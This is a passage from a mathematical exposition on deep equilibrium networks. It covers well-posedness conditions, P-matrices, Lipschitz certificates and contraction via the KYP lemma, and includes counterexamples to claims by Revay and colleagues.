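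2. The map p_α never moves two numbers further apart. Applied to every unit, it therefore never increases the weighted distance between two vectors.

3. The affine step z − αF(z) multiplies squared distances by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L². This is less than 1 if α < 2m/L².

4. For such an α, each iteration shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. By the contraction mapping theorem, there is exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any start.

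This method is called forward-backward splitting. The iteration itself doesn't contain Λ, which is needed only for the proof and for finding a safe α. For ReLU, p_α is ReLU again, so the update is

z ← max(0, (1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

With α = 1 this is the plain iteration z ← φ(Wz + Ux + b), which can fail to converge even if the model is well-posed. For example, one unit with w = −3 and Ux + b = 1 has the solution z = ¼, but the plain iteration started from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Here m = L = 4, so the iteration converges for any α below ½, and α = ¼ gives the solution in one step. The equation can therefore have a solution even when a solver fails to converge.

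Winston and Kolter also used Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every α > 0 and usually needs fewer iterations, but it requires the inverse of I + α(I − W).

Revay and colleagues have a second existence proof, in which the solution is the resting point of a contracting differential equation.

### A minimisation problem only in the symmetric case

Revay and colleagues also state that solving the DEQ is equivalent to minimising the strongly convex function

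J(z) = ½zᵀΛ(I − W)z − (Ux + b)ᵀΛz + Σ λ_i f(z_i),

and they deduce existence from the fact that such a function has exactly one minimiser. This is right only if ΛW is symmetric, for the same reason as in the case Λ = I in the first section. The gradient of the first term is ½(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)z, whereas the inclusion, multiplied by Λ, contains Λ(I − W)z. The two agree for all z only when ΛW = WᵀΛ.

A two-unit ReLU network shows the difference. Let W = [0 4; 0 0] and Ux + b = (0, 1). This is the two-unit chain from the earlier sections with its units in reverse order, so z₂ = max(0, 1) = 1 and z₁ = max(0, 4z₂) = 4. The multiplier from the first section, which becomes Λ = diag(1, 5) in this order, satisfies the well-posedness inequality. The function to minimise over z ≥ 0 is then

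J(z) = ½(z₁² − 4z₁z₂ + 5z₂²) − 5z₂.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives z₁ = 2z₂ and z₂ = 5, so the minimiser is (10, 5), not (4, 1). With Λ = diag(1, 8), which also satisfies the inequality, the minimiser moves to (4, 2). The network's solution can't depend on Λ, because Λ is not part of the network.

Feed-forward networks with two or more hidden layers are in the symmetric case only if all weights between hidden layers are zero, because their W is strictly triangular, and so is ΛW.

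The well-posedness theorem still holds when ΛW is not symmetric. In their appendix, Revay and colleagues rewrite the minimisation problem as the inclusion, and the argument from the inclusion works for every W. Some solvers do lose their convergence guarantee. For their convolutional networks, Revay and colleagues used FISTA, an accelerated method for convex minimisation. Its standard convergence proof needs an objective function, so it doesn't cover a non-symmetric ΛW. Forward-backward and Peaceman–Rachford splitting need only the inclusion.

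### One certificate for both properties

As the proof of the Lipschitz bound showed, any Λ that satisfies the strict Lipschitz inequality also satisfies the well-posedness inequality. In the chain with W = [0 0; 4 0], for instance, the multiplier Λ̂ = diag(16, 1) gave the exact bound γ = 4. The same multiplier gives

2Λ̂ − Λ̂W − WᵀΛ̂ = [32 −4; −4 2],

which has determinant 48 and is positive definite. One run of the solver thus proves that the output exists, that it is unique, and that it changes by at most γ times the change in the input. For activations that sort their inputs, a Lipschitz LMI can hold although the equation has no solution.

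The number m gives a cruder Lipschitz bound without another semidefinite program. Subtract the inclusions for two inputs and take the weighted inner product with Δz. The contribution of ∂f is nonnegative, which leaves

m‖Δz‖²_Λ ≤ ΔzᵀΛUΔx, and so ‖Δz‖_Λ ≤ (1/m)‖UΔx‖_Λ.

For one unit, m = 1 − w, and this is the factor 1/(1 − w) from the previous section.

### Conditions on the size of W

Simpler tests for well-posedness require the feedback weights to be small. If ‖W‖ < 1, the plain iteration shrinks all Euclidean distances, so it converges to a single solution. El Ghaoui and colleagues instead measured size by λ_pf(|W|), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix |W| whose entries are the absolute values of those in W. If λ_pf(|W|) < 1, the plain iteration again converges to the only solution. A stricter but simpler condition is that the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1. Unlike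 the eigenvalue condition, it is convex in W.

These tests ignore the sign of the feedback, as does the cruder one-unit argument in the previous section. Neither ‖W‖ nor λ_pf(|W|) is always smaller. *Hierarchical Selective Recruitment in Linear-Threshold Brain Networks, Part I* (Nozari and Cortés, 2018) shows this with two small examples. The paper studies models of brain activity whose equilibria satisfy the ReLU equation.

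Winston and Kolter require I − W ⪰ mI for some m > 0, where the comparison applies to the symmetric part of I − W. This is the well-posedness inequality with Λ = I. The condition allows any amount of negative self-feedback, but they note that W often stops satisfying it during training unless something enforces it.

The chain W = [0 4; 0 0] fails this condition, although Λ = diag(1, 5) works. To see what Λ does, rescale the hidden units. Multiplying the well-posedness inequality by Λ^(−1/2) on both sides gives

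2I − W̃ − W̃ᵀ ≻ 0, with w̃_ij = w_ij √(λ_i/λ_j).

So the inequality is equivalent to the condition with Λ = I holding after a suitable rescaling of the hidden units. In the chain, rescaling turns the weight 4 into 4/√5 ≈ 1.79, and a single connection of this kind satisfies the condition if its weight is below 2. Rescaling doesn't change the output of a ReLU network, but it can change whether the condition with Λ = I holds. An example is doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it.

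Revay and colleagues illustrate the difference with W = [0 W₁₂; 0 W₂₂]. With Λ = I, the condition is W₁₂² < 4(1 − W₂₂), which rules out a strong connection between the units. If Λ is free, the condition reduces to W₂₂ < 1, because a large enough λ₂ compensates for any W₁₂. For ReLU, W₂₂ < 1 is also necessary.

Here is how the tests compare on three networks with two units:

| W | ‖W‖ | λ_pf(\|W\|) | Λ = I | A Λ that works |
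|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0 4; 0 0] | 4 | 0 | fails | diag(1, 5) |
| [0 −3; 3 0] | 3 | 3 | passes | I |
| [0 −8; 1 0] | 8 | 2.83 | fails | diag(1, 8) |

All three networks are well-posed. In the last one, Λ = diag(1, 8) gives ΛW = [0 −8; 8 0]. This matrix and its transpose sum to zero, which leaves only 2Λ.

Every W that passes one of the size tests also satisfies the well-posedness inequality. If ‖W‖ < 1, then zᵀWz < zᵀz for every nonzero z, so Λ = I works. The case λ_pf(|W|) < 1 follows from a known result on H-matrices, which are matrices whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest of their rows after a suitable rescaling. *A gallery of diagonal stability conditions with structured matrices (and review papers)* (Sun, 2023) includes this result in a survey of diagonally stable matrices, which are matrices M for which some positive diagonal Λ makes ΛM + MᵀΛ positive definite. The well-posedness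 inequality is the condition that I − W is diagonally stable.

The margin m in Winston and Kolter's condition also protects against errors in the weights. If W changes by a matrix E with ‖E‖ < m, then I − W − E still satisfies the condition with margin m − ‖E‖. This matters when engineers store the weights with fewer bits. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies that setting and starts from the same inclusion.

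### The exact condition for ReLU

For ReLU there is a condition on W that is both necessary and sufficient. Let s = z − v, the amount by which ReLU raises its input. An active unit has z_i > 0 and s_i = 0, and an inactive unit has z_i = 0 and s_i ≥ 0. The equation z = max(0, Wz + Ux + b) therefore says that

s = (I − W)z − Ux − b, z ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and zᵀs = 0.

This is a linear complementarity problem, in which a linear equation relates two nonnegative vectors and, in each position, at least one of them is zero. Roboticists use such problems to describe contact, because a robot's foot can press on the floor only when the gap between them is zero. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, wrote feed-forward ReLU networks in this form to analyse the robot and its controller as one system.

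A ReLU network is well-posed if and only if I − W is a P-matrix, meaning that all its principal minors are positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the submatrix formed by keeping some set of rows and the same set of columns. *Two Choices are Enough for P-LCPs, USOs, and Colorful Tangents* (Borzechowski, Fearnley and colleagues, 2024) cites the classical theorem behind this criterion, which states that a linear complementarity problem with matrix M has exactly one solution for every constant vector if and only if M is a P-matrix. Nozari and Cortés proved the same criterion for a ReLU that saturates at an upper limit, leaving aside a set of matrices W of measure zero.

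Each principal minor corresponds to one pattern of active units. While the pattern stays the same, z − max(0, Wz + Ux + b) is an affine function of z, and the minor is the determinant of its linear part. If the determinant changes sign between patterns, the function folds back on itself. For example, with one unit and w = 2, z − max(0, 2z + x) has slope 1 while the unit is inactive and slope −1 while it is active. It therefore takes some values twice and others never, which is why the equation in the first section could have two solutions or none.

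The P-matrix condition is also sufficient for every other slope-restricted activation. Wu and Shen (2020), in *On the unique solution of the generalized absolute value equation*, quote the result that M is a P-matrix exactly when MD + I − D is invertible for every diagonal D with entries between 0 and 1. For M = I − W this matrix is I − WD, which is invertible exactly when I − DW is. The difference Δz between any two solutions satisfies Δz = DWΔz, where D contains the slopes of the activations between them. Since I − DW is invertible, Δz = 0 and the solutions coincide. Invertibility also gives existence. The possible matrices D form a closed and bounded set, so there is a c > 0 such that I − DW never shrinks a vector to less than c times its length. The map z ↦ z − φ(Wz + Ux + b) therefore keeps any two points at least c times as far apart as they were. A continuous map of n-dimensional space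 into itself with this property is onto, so some z maps to 0, and that z is a solution.

For other activations, the condition may not be necessary. A sigmoid unit with w = 2 has exactly one solution for every bias, because the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so the right-hand side grows at most half as fast as z. With a bounded activation such as tanh, the equation always has at least one solution, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but it can have more than one. For example, z = tanh(2z) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96.

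### From two units to three

The well-posedness inequality implies that I − W is a P-matrix, meaning that all its principal minors are positive. If Λ(I − W) has a positive definite symmetric part, then so does each of its principal submatrices, and every real matrix with a positive definite symmetric part has a positive determinant. Each principal minor of Λ(I − W) is the corresponding minor of I − W multiplied by positive factors λ_i, so the principal minors of I − W are also positive.

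For two units, the converse holds as well. Suppose that I − W is a P-matrix and that w₁₂ and w₂₁ are both nonzero. Choose λ₁ = |w₂₁| and λ₂ = |w₁₂|. If the two weights have opposite signs, the off-diagonal entries of 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ cancel, and the diagonal entries are positive. If they have the same sign, the determinant is

4|w₁₂w₂₁| [(1 − w₁₁)(1 − w₂₂) − w₁₂w₂₁],

and the square bracket is the determinant of I − W, which is positive. If one of the weights is zero, making one λ much larger than the other is enough, as in the chain.

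Nozari and Cortés give an example from neuroscience, the Wilson–Cowan model, in which one unit represents all excitatory neurons and the other all inhibitory ones. With a, c, d and e positive, the feedback matrix has the form W = [a −c; d −e]. The principal minors of I − W are 1 − a, 1 + e and (1 − a)(1 + e) + cd, so the model is well-posed exactly when a < 1, however strong the inhibition is. The condition λ_pf(|W|) < 1 would also limit e and the product cd.

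With three units, the P-matrix condition and the well-posedness inequality come apart. Let

W = [0 −3 0; 0 0 −3; −3 0 0].

The units form a ring in which each one inhibits the next. All principal minors of I − W with one or two rows equal 1, and the full determinant is 1 + 27 = 28. So I − W is a P-matrix, and the network is well-posed. But the well-posedness inequality would require

[2λ₁ 3λ₁ 3λ₃; 3λ₁ 2λ₂ 3λ₂; 3λ₃ 3λ₂ 2λ₃] ≻ 0.

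The quadratic form of this matrix equals 2λ₂ − 4λ₁, 2λ₃ − 4λ₂ and 2λ₁ − 4λ₃ at the vectors (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). These values add up to −2(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), so at least one of them is negative whatever the multipliers are, and no Λ makes the matrix positive semidefinite.

Test vectors can always settle the question this way. By a theorem of Barker, Berman and Plemmons that Sun includes, no suitable Λ exists exactly when some nonzero positive semidefinite H makes every diagonal entry of H(I − W) zero or negative. Here, H = [2 −1 −1; −1 2 −1; −1 −1 2] makes all three entries −1. Such an H proves that the inequality has no solution. A solver's failure to find a solution is not proof, because numerical trouble might have caused it.

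If the inhibitory weights are −k instead of −3, the determinant is 1 + k³, so the ring is well-posed for every k > 0, but a suitable Λ exists only for k < 2. This limit is a case of the secant criterion, an exact test for diagonal stability in loops with negative feedback. For three units, the criterion requires the product of the loop's three strengths to be below 8, and with weights of −3 that product is 27. *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) builds on the secant criterion to study biochemical reactions.

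According to Sun, the two conditions agree for symmetric and triangular matrices, and when every weight between different units is positive or zero. So they can differ only if there are at least three units, some inhibition and a W that is neither symmetric nor triangular. *Complex-balanced equilibria of generalized mass-action systems* (2019) notes that explicit formulas for diagonal stability exist only up to dimension three. For larger matrices one has to solve the LMI.

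The gap also affects the Lipschitz bound. With U = W_o = I, the ring's Lipschitz constant is about 3.3, reached when two units are active. The Lipschitz inequality cannot hold for any γ, because it would imply the well-posedness inequality, which fails for the ring. The semidefinite program therefore certifies no bound for this network, even though the network is well-posed and only moderately sensitive.

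Replacing the inequality with the P-matrix test would require a lot of computation. A matrix with n rows has 2ⁿ − 1 principal minors, and Nozari and Cortés note that the test is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. The well-posedness inequality is an LMI with n unknowns, which a solver can handle in polynomial time.

Finding z may be hard even when I − W is known to be a P-matrix. In 2024, Borzechowski and colleagues described the complexity of linear complementarity problems with P-matrices as a major open question, with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Forward-backward splitting, the simple solver that comes with the well-posedness inequality, fails on the ring. If Ux + b = (1, 1, 1), the only solution is z = (¼, ¼, ¼). Near it, the update multiplies some deviations by a complex factor of 1 + α(0.5 ± 2.6i), whose absolute value exceeds 1 for every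 step size α > 0, so the iteration spirals away from the solution. In the differential equation v̇ = −v + Wφ(v) + Ux + b, the three units likewise keep oscillating unless they start with equal values.

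## What do the KYP lemma and frequency-domain inequalities simplify?

In their second existence proof, Revay and colleagues let the vector v that enters the activation change over time according to the differential equation

v̇ = −v + Wφ(v) + Ux + b,

where v̇ is the rate of change of v, and x and b stay fixed. At a rest point v̇ is zero, so v = Wφ(v) + Ux + b, and z = φ(v) solves the DEQ's equation. Conversely, every solution z gives the rest point v = Wz + Ux + b. So the DEQ is well-posed exactly when the differential equation has exactly one rest point for every x and b.

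Trajectories can stay bounded without ever settling down. Manchester and colleagues note that recurrent networks with sigmoid activations can even be chaotic, with nearby trajectories rapidly moving apart. Contraction in a constant metric rules this out. It means that there are a matrix Π ≻ 0 and a rate c > 0 such that any two trajectories satisfy

‖v(t) − v′(t)‖_Π ≤ e^(−ct) ‖v(0) − v′(0)‖_Π, where ‖u‖_Π = √(uᵀΠu).

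A contracting equation has exactly one rest point. The map that takes each starting point to its position one unit of time later shrinks all distances by at least the factor e^(−c), so by the contraction mapping theorem exactly one point returns to itself. The trajectory of that point is a closed loop, and every point on the loop also returns to itself after one unit of time. Since only one point does so, the loop is a single point, which is the rest point.

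### An LMI for contraction

Take two trajectories with the same x and b. The input terms cancel, so Δv̇ = −Δv + WΔz, and the squared distance ‖Δv‖²_Π changes at the rate

2ΔvᵀΠ(−Δv + WΔz).

This has to be negative for every Δz that the activation can produce from Δv. As in the proof of the Lipschitz bound, the quadratic constraint (Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz ≥ 0 can stand in for the activation. It is enough to find Π and a positive diagonal Λ with

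2ΔvᵀΠ(−Δv + WΔz) + 2(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz < 0

for all vectors Δv and Δz that are not both zero. In matrix form, the condition is

[−2Π, ΠW; WᵀΠ, 0] + [0, Λ; Λ, −2Λ] ≺ 0.

This is the contraction LMI of Revay and colleagues. Its top left block is −2Π, so any solution has Π ≻ 0. The strict inequality also leaves a margin, which gives the rate c. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) certifies a chosen rate by replacing −2Π with −2(1 − c)Π and ≺ with ⪯. The product cΠ is not linear in the unknowns, so a solver has to try one value of c at a time.

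Their paper also covers a second differential equation with the same equilibria, ż = −z + φ(Wz + Ux + b), in which the state is the output of the activation. They show that W passes the contraction test for one of the two equations exactly when Wᵀ passes it for the other.

The contraction inequality has many more unknowns than the well-posedness inequality. For the networks with 80 hidden units from the earlier sections, it has 160 rows and 3,320 unknowns (80 in Λ and 80 × 81/2 = 3,240 in Π), compared with 80 rows and 80 unknowns for well-posedness. With 1,000 hidden units, Π alone would have 500,500 unknowns.

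Even so, the LMI takes far less computation than a direct test. For ReLU, a direct test would check a given Π for every pattern of active units, which Gokhale and colleagues point out takes 2ⁿ matrix inequalities. The LMI replaces them with a single condition that may be stricter. How much stricter depends on which nonlinearities it has to cover. *Contractivity Analysis and Control Design for Lur'e Systems* (2025) studies linear systems in feedback with a nonlinearity. It proves that, for a fixed weight in the quadratic constraint, matrix inequalities of this type are necessary and sufficient for one Π to work for every nonlinearity that satisfies the constraint. That class also contains functions in which one unit's output depends on other units' inputs, so a particular DEQ may contract even if the LMI has no solution.

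### The lemma and its easy half

The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma removes Π from inequalities of this kind. Let A be an n × n matrix, B an n × m matrix and M a symmetric matrix with n + m rows, all of them real. In its strict form, the lemma states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. Some symmetric matrix Π satisfies [AᵀΠ + ΠA, ΠB; BᵀΠ, 0] + M ≺ 0.

2. For every frequency ω, including ω = ∞, every nonzero complex vector h = (p, q) with jωp = Ap + Bq satisfies h*Mh < 0.

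Here j is the imaginary unit, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and the equation becomes p = 0 at ω = ∞. The second condition is the frequency-domain inequality. Its vectors describe steady oscillations of the linear system ṗ = Ap + Bq, in which an input q e^(jωt) can keep the state oscillating as p e^(jωt). If A has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis, then p = (jωI − A)⁻¹Bq, which leaves one matrix inequality in q at each frequency.

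The first condition implies the second by direct calculation. Suppose Π satisfies the LMI. A real matrix that is negative definite for real vectors is also negative definite for complex ones, so the LMI still holds when it is multiplied by h* on the left and h on the right. The terms with Π are

p*AᵀΠp + p*ΠAp + p*ΠBq + q*BᵀΠp = (Ap + Bq)*Πp + p*Π(Ap + Bq).

Now replace Ap + Bq with jωp:

(jωp)*Πp + p*Π(jωp) = −jω p*Πp + jω p*Πp = 0.

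The terms with Π cancel at every finite ω, leaving only h*Mh, which must be negative. They also vanish at ω = ∞, where p is zero. Physically, they cancel at finite ω because the squared length of the state in the metric Π returns to its starting value after each full oscillation, so its average rate of change is zero for any Π.

The converse is harder to prove because we must show that a Π exists. One proof is by contradiction. If no Π exists, the same kind of duality that gave the test matrix H in the previous section gives a nonzero positive semidefinite H such that the trace of HM is at least 0 and the terms with Π cancel for every Π. Such an H is a sum of matrices hh*, where each vector h = (p, q) satisfies jωp = Ap + Bq for some frequency ω, possibly infinite. At least one of these vectors has h*Mh ≥ 0, which contradicts the second condition.

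*Parameter-Dependent S-Procedure And Yakubovich Lemma* credits the strict statement of the KYP lemma to work by Vladimir Yakubovich from 1962 and 1964 and argues for calling it the Yakubovich lemma.

*KYP Lemma for Non-Strict Inequalities and the associated Minimax Theorem* (Megretski, 2010) shows that the strict form holds for arbitrary A and B. Its version with ⪯ instead of ≺ requires the pair (A, B) to be controllable, meaning that the input can steer the state anywhere. In the contraction LMI for DEQs, A = −I and B = W, so the pair is controllable only if W is invertible. Feed-forward networks never meet this condition because their W is strictly triangular.

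*A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (Scholl, 2026) gives a non-strict version of the KYP lemma with weaker assumptions. The frequency-domain inequality must hold strictly at one or more frequencies, and any eigenvalue of A on the imaginary axis must be controllable. Every DEQ meets both conditions, because A = −I has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis and the inequality reduces to −2Λ ≺ 0 at very high frequencies.

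### The frequency-domain inequality of a DEQ

With A = −I and B = W, the oscillation equation is jωp = −p + Wq, so

p = gWq, where g = 1/(1 + jω).

The matrix M is [0, Λ; Λ, −2Λ], and multiplying out gives

h*Mh = p*Λq + q*Λp − 2q*Λq = −q*(2Λ − gΛW − g*WᵀΛ)q.

By the KYP lemma, the contraction LMI therefore has a solution Π for a given Λ exactly when

2Λ − gΛW − g*WᵀΛ ≻ 0 for every ω.

Π has disappeared, and W now appears multiplied by the complex number g. This number describes how the differential equation filters an oscillation, which it makes smaller and delays:

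| ω | g | Size of g | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.4j | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.5j | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.1 − 0.3j | 0.32 | 72° |

As ω grows, g tends to 0 and the lag to 90°. All these values lie on one circle. Subtracting ½ from g gives

g − ½ = ½ (1 − jω)/(1 + jω),

and the fraction has absolute value 1, because its numerator and denominator are complex conjugates. So g traces the circle with centre ½ and radius ½. Positive frequencies give the lower half and negative frequencies the upper half. Since all the matrices are real, the inequality at −ω is the complex conjugate of the one at ω, and checking ω ≥ 0 is enough.

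At ω = 0, g equals 1 and the condition becomes

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0,

which is exactly the well-posedness inequality. At the opposite end of the circle g is 0, and the condition 2Λ ≻ 0 always holds.

### When ΛW is symmetric, one frequency is enough

Suppose ΛW = WᵀΛ. The two terms with g then contain the same matrix, so their imaginary parts cancel:

gΛW + g*WᵀΛ = (g + g*)ΛW = 2rΛW,

where r = 1/(1 + ω²) is the real part of g. This number lies between 0 and 1, and

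2Λ − 2rΛW = r(2Λ − 2ΛW) + (1 − r)2Λ.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two matrices. The first is positive definite by the well-posedness inequality and the second because Λ is positive. So their average is positive definite at every frequency, and the KYP lemma supplies a Π that nobody has to compute. For 80 hidden units, the problem shrinks from 3,320 unknowns to 80. (If ΛW is not symmetric, the imaginary parts don't cancel, and the next section deals with that case.)

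The remaining inequality simplifies when ΛW is symmetric. The rescaled matrix Λ^(1/2)WΛ^(−1/2) is then also symmetric and has the same eigenvalues as W, so the inequality holds exactly when every eigenvalue of W is below 1. If W itself is symmetric, one can take Λ = I and compute the largest eigenvalue of W instead of solving a semidefinite program.

The argument with monotone operators already proved that z exists. The new conclusion is that the differential equation converges. The rate is again explicit when W is symmetric, provided it is also invertible. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues, 2023) shows that trajectories contract at the rate 1 − α if the largest eigenvalue α of W lies between 0 and 1, and at the rate 1 if all eigenvalues are negative. For ReLU, 1 − α is the best possible rate, because the slowest direction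 decays at exactly that rate while all units are active.

Centorrino and colleagues also give a formula for the metric. In the later work of Gokhale and colleagues, a second formula covers symmetric matrices that are not invertible. Applied to the equation for v, it gives a Π with the same eigenvectors as W. An eigenvector with eigenvalue w gets the weight

1/(1 + √(1 − w/α))².

For example, let

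W = [−5.75 −6.25; −6.25 −5.75].

Its eigenvalues are 0.5 for the direction (1, −1) and −12 for the direction (1, 1). Both are below 1, so the network is well-posed and its differential equation contracts, here at rate 0.5. The weights are 1 and 1/36, and multiplying them by 72 gives Π = [37 −35; −35 37].

Euclidean distance does not work as the metric here, because it can grow temporarily even while the trajectories approach each other in the fixed metric Π. Suppose that the first ReLU unit is active and the second inactive in both trajectories, and that Δv = (1, −3). Then Δz = (1, 0) and Δv̇ = (−6.75, −3.25). The squared Euclidean distance is 10 and grows at a rate of 6, while the squared distance in Π is 580 and falls at a rate of 968. Without the lemma, a solver would have to search for a suitable norm.

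### Other cases in which zero frequency decides

If W has no negative entries, zero frequency is again the hardest. For a complex vector q, let |q| be the vector of its absolute values. The terms with g then contribute at most 2|g| |q|ᵀΛW|q|, and |g| is never above 1. So

q*(2Λ − gΛW − g*WᵀΛ)q ≥ |q|ᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)|q| > 0.

With such weights, v̇ = −v + Wz is a positive system, meaning that its state stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative and the inputs are nonnegative. Rantzer (2012) shows in *On the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma for Positive Systems* that important versions of the lemma need only a diagonal matrix for these systems instead of a general symmetric one. For 80 hidden units, Π would then have 80 unknowns instead of 3,240.

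The cruder assumption that each activation is 1-Lipschitz also makes zero frequency decisive, and it does so for every W. The constraint becomes ΔvᵀΛΔv − ΔzᵀΛΔz ≥ 0, and the frequency-domain inequality is

Λ − |g|²WᵀΛW ≻ 0.

Only the size of g appears, and it is largest at ω = 0. The result, Λ − WᵀΛW ≻ 0, is a small-gain condition, which means the feedback must not amplify signals. Scholl obtains the classical small-gain theorem from the KYP lemma in the same way. Like the size tests in the previous section, this condition does not depend on the sign of the feedback. The slope restriction does account for the sign, but then the lag of g matters as well as its size.

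A different activation changes only M in the lemma. That includes activations that sort their inputs, to which a later section turns.

### The usual direction

Engineers mostly use the KYP lemma to turn an inequality that must hold at every frequency ω into one finite LMI. *Phase Analysis of MIMO LTI Systems* (2019) introduces the lemma this way. The inequality might require, for instance, that a controlled machine not amplify vibrations beyond some factor. A computer can test only finitely many frequencies, so it could miss a narrow peak between two of them. The LMI covers every frequency at once, but Π adds n(n + 1)/2 unknowns. A generalised version of the lemma does the same for a limited range of frequencies.

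Scholl contrasts two traditions that need different halves of the lemma. Researchers who use integral quadratic constraints, which bound signals over time, start from a frequency-domain inequality and look for an LMI that guarantees it, so they need only the easy half. Those who use Lyapunov functions, such as the squared distance ‖Δv‖²_Π, start from an LMI and look for a frequency-domain inequality that guarantees the LMI has a solution, which requires the hard half.

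The existence proof of Revay and colleagues belongs to the second group. It starts from a Λ that satisfies the inequality at ω = 0, extends the inequality to all other frequencies, and concludes that Π exists. The extension removes the need to check every ω. Without it, we would replace a finite LMI with 3,320 unknowns with infinitely many inequalities in 80 unknowns.

### Zero frequency for the equilibrium, all frequencies for convergence

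Nothing oscillates at ω = 0, and p = Wq. This is the relation Δv = WΔz between two solutions of the DEQ with the same input, from which the uniqueness proof in the previous section started. Putting Δv = WΔz directly into the contraction LMI gives

−2ΔzᵀWᵀΠWΔz + 2ΔzᵀWᵀΠWΔz + 2ΔzᵀΛ(W − I)Δz < 0.

At zero frequency, the terms with Π cancel, leaving the well-posedness inequality. So for any W, a Λ that proves contraction also proves well-posedness. The other frequencies compare trajectories that are still changing, while the feedback lags behind the state.

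The Lipschitz inequality is also a statement at zero frequency, because it compares equilibria for two constant inputs. If the inputs vary over time, one can ask instead for a bound on the total change in the output,

∫‖Δy‖² dt ≤ γ² ∫‖Δx‖² dt,

for trajectories with the same starting point. Combining this goal with the activation constraint and applying the KYP lemma gives the condition

2Λ − gΛW − g*WᵀΛ − (1/γ)W_oᵀW_o − (|g|²/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0 for every ω.

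At ω = 0 this is exactly the Lipschitz inequality. Revay and colleagues note that a bound for varying inputs is also a bound for constant ones. If two constant inputs are held for long enough, the initial phase contributes negligibly to the integrals.

The reverse fails even for one unit. Let w = −3 and U = W_o = 1. The Lipschitz constant of the DEQ is ¼, and the condition at ω = 0 certifies every γ above that. At ω = ∞ the condition is 2λ > 1/γ, which rules out the multipliers λ that worked for γ near ¼. Imposing the condition at all frequencies raises the smallest certifiable bound to 1/√12 ≈ 0.289. The negative feedback takes time to build up after the input changes, so it dampens a varying input less reliably than a constant one. ΛW is symmetric for a single unit, so checking ω = 0 is enough to prove convergence, but it is not enough to certify a bound over all frequencies.

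On an ordinary computer, a DEQ needs only z, which can be found without following the differential equation. Gokhale and colleagues point out that Peaceman–Rachford splitting, one of the solvers from the previous section, works for a larger set of weight matrices than contraction allows. They prefer the differential equation for large graph networks, because splitting requires inverting a huge matrix, which destroys its sparsity, whereas the differential equation lets each node compute using only its neighbours.

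Convergence matters most when the differential equation describes the network itself, as in an analogue circuit or a model of the brain. Since x and b cancel in Δv̇, contraction also holds for inputs that change over time, and the effect of the circuit's starting state decays at the rate c. A known Π can also help a digital computer find the solution. Revay and colleagues show that at any trial point other than the solution, the current value of v̇ and Π together determine a half-space that must contain the solution. Cutting-plane methods can use this half-space to narrow the search.

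## Does the simplified condition still guarantee contraction when the weights are not symmetric?

The simplified condition does not guarantee contraction without symmetry. Revay and colleagues state that if some positive diagonal Λ satisfies the well-posedness inequality, then the differential equation v̇ = −v + Wφ(v) + Ux + b contracts in a constant metric. This is true if ΛW is symmetric, but otherwise even a two-unit network can satisfy the inequality and fail to contract. The mistake does not affect the Lipschitz bound.

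### The missing imaginary part

By the KYP lemma, contraction follows if the well-posedness inequality extends to

2Λ − gΛW − g*WᵀΛ ≻ 0 for every ω, where g = 1/(1 + jω).

The proof by Revay and colleagues replaces both g and g* with their real part r = 1/(1 + ω²). It shows correctly that 2Λ − rΛW − rWᵀΛ is positive definite, and then treats this as the inequality with g. But the two differ:

gΛW + g*WᵀΛ = r(ΛW + WᵀΛ) + j Im(g)(ΛW − WᵀΛ).

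The proof drops the last term, which is zero at ω = 0 and ω = ∞ because Im(g) is zero there. At every other frequency, the term is zero only if ΛW = WᵀΛ. Its coefficient is largest in magnitude at ω = 1, where Im(g) = −½.

The gap is easy to overlook because qᵀ(ΛW − WᵀΛ)q is zero for every real q. The term matters only for complex q, which describe oscillations in which the units are out of phase with each other.

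A little asymmetry does no harm. Rescale the hidden units to get W̃ = Λ^(1/2)WΛ^(−1/2), and split this matrix into its symmetric part and its antisymmetric part K = ½(W̃ − W̃ᵀ). Let μ be the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, so that the well-posedness inequality says μ < 1. After the same rescaling and division by 2, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix in the frequency-domain inequality is at least

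1 − rμ − |Im(g)| ‖K‖ = (ω² − ‖K‖ω + 1 − μ)/(1 + ω²) for ω ≥ 0.

If ‖K‖ < 2√(1 − μ), the numerator is positive at every frequency, so the network contracts. Feed-forward networks always satisfy this bound, because a suitable Λ can make all entries of W̃ arbitrarily small.

### A two-unit counterexample

With the weight matrix W = [0 4; −4 0], unit 2 excites unit 1, and unit 1 inhibits unit 2 equally strongly. Since W + Wᵀ = 0, the well-posedness inequality with Λ = I reduces to 2I ≻ 0, which holds.

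Now check the frequency ω = 1, where g = ½ − ½j. With Λ = I, the matrix in the frequency-domain inequality is

[2 4j; −4j 2].

Its eigenvalues are 6 and −2, so the inequality fails. The vector q = (1, j) is an eigenvector for −2 and describes an oscillation in which unit 2 leads unit 1 by a quarter of a cycle.

Another Λ doesn't help. Only the ratio of the two multipliers matters, so let Λ = diag(1, α) with α > 0. The determinant at ω = 1 is then

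4α − 8(1 + α²).

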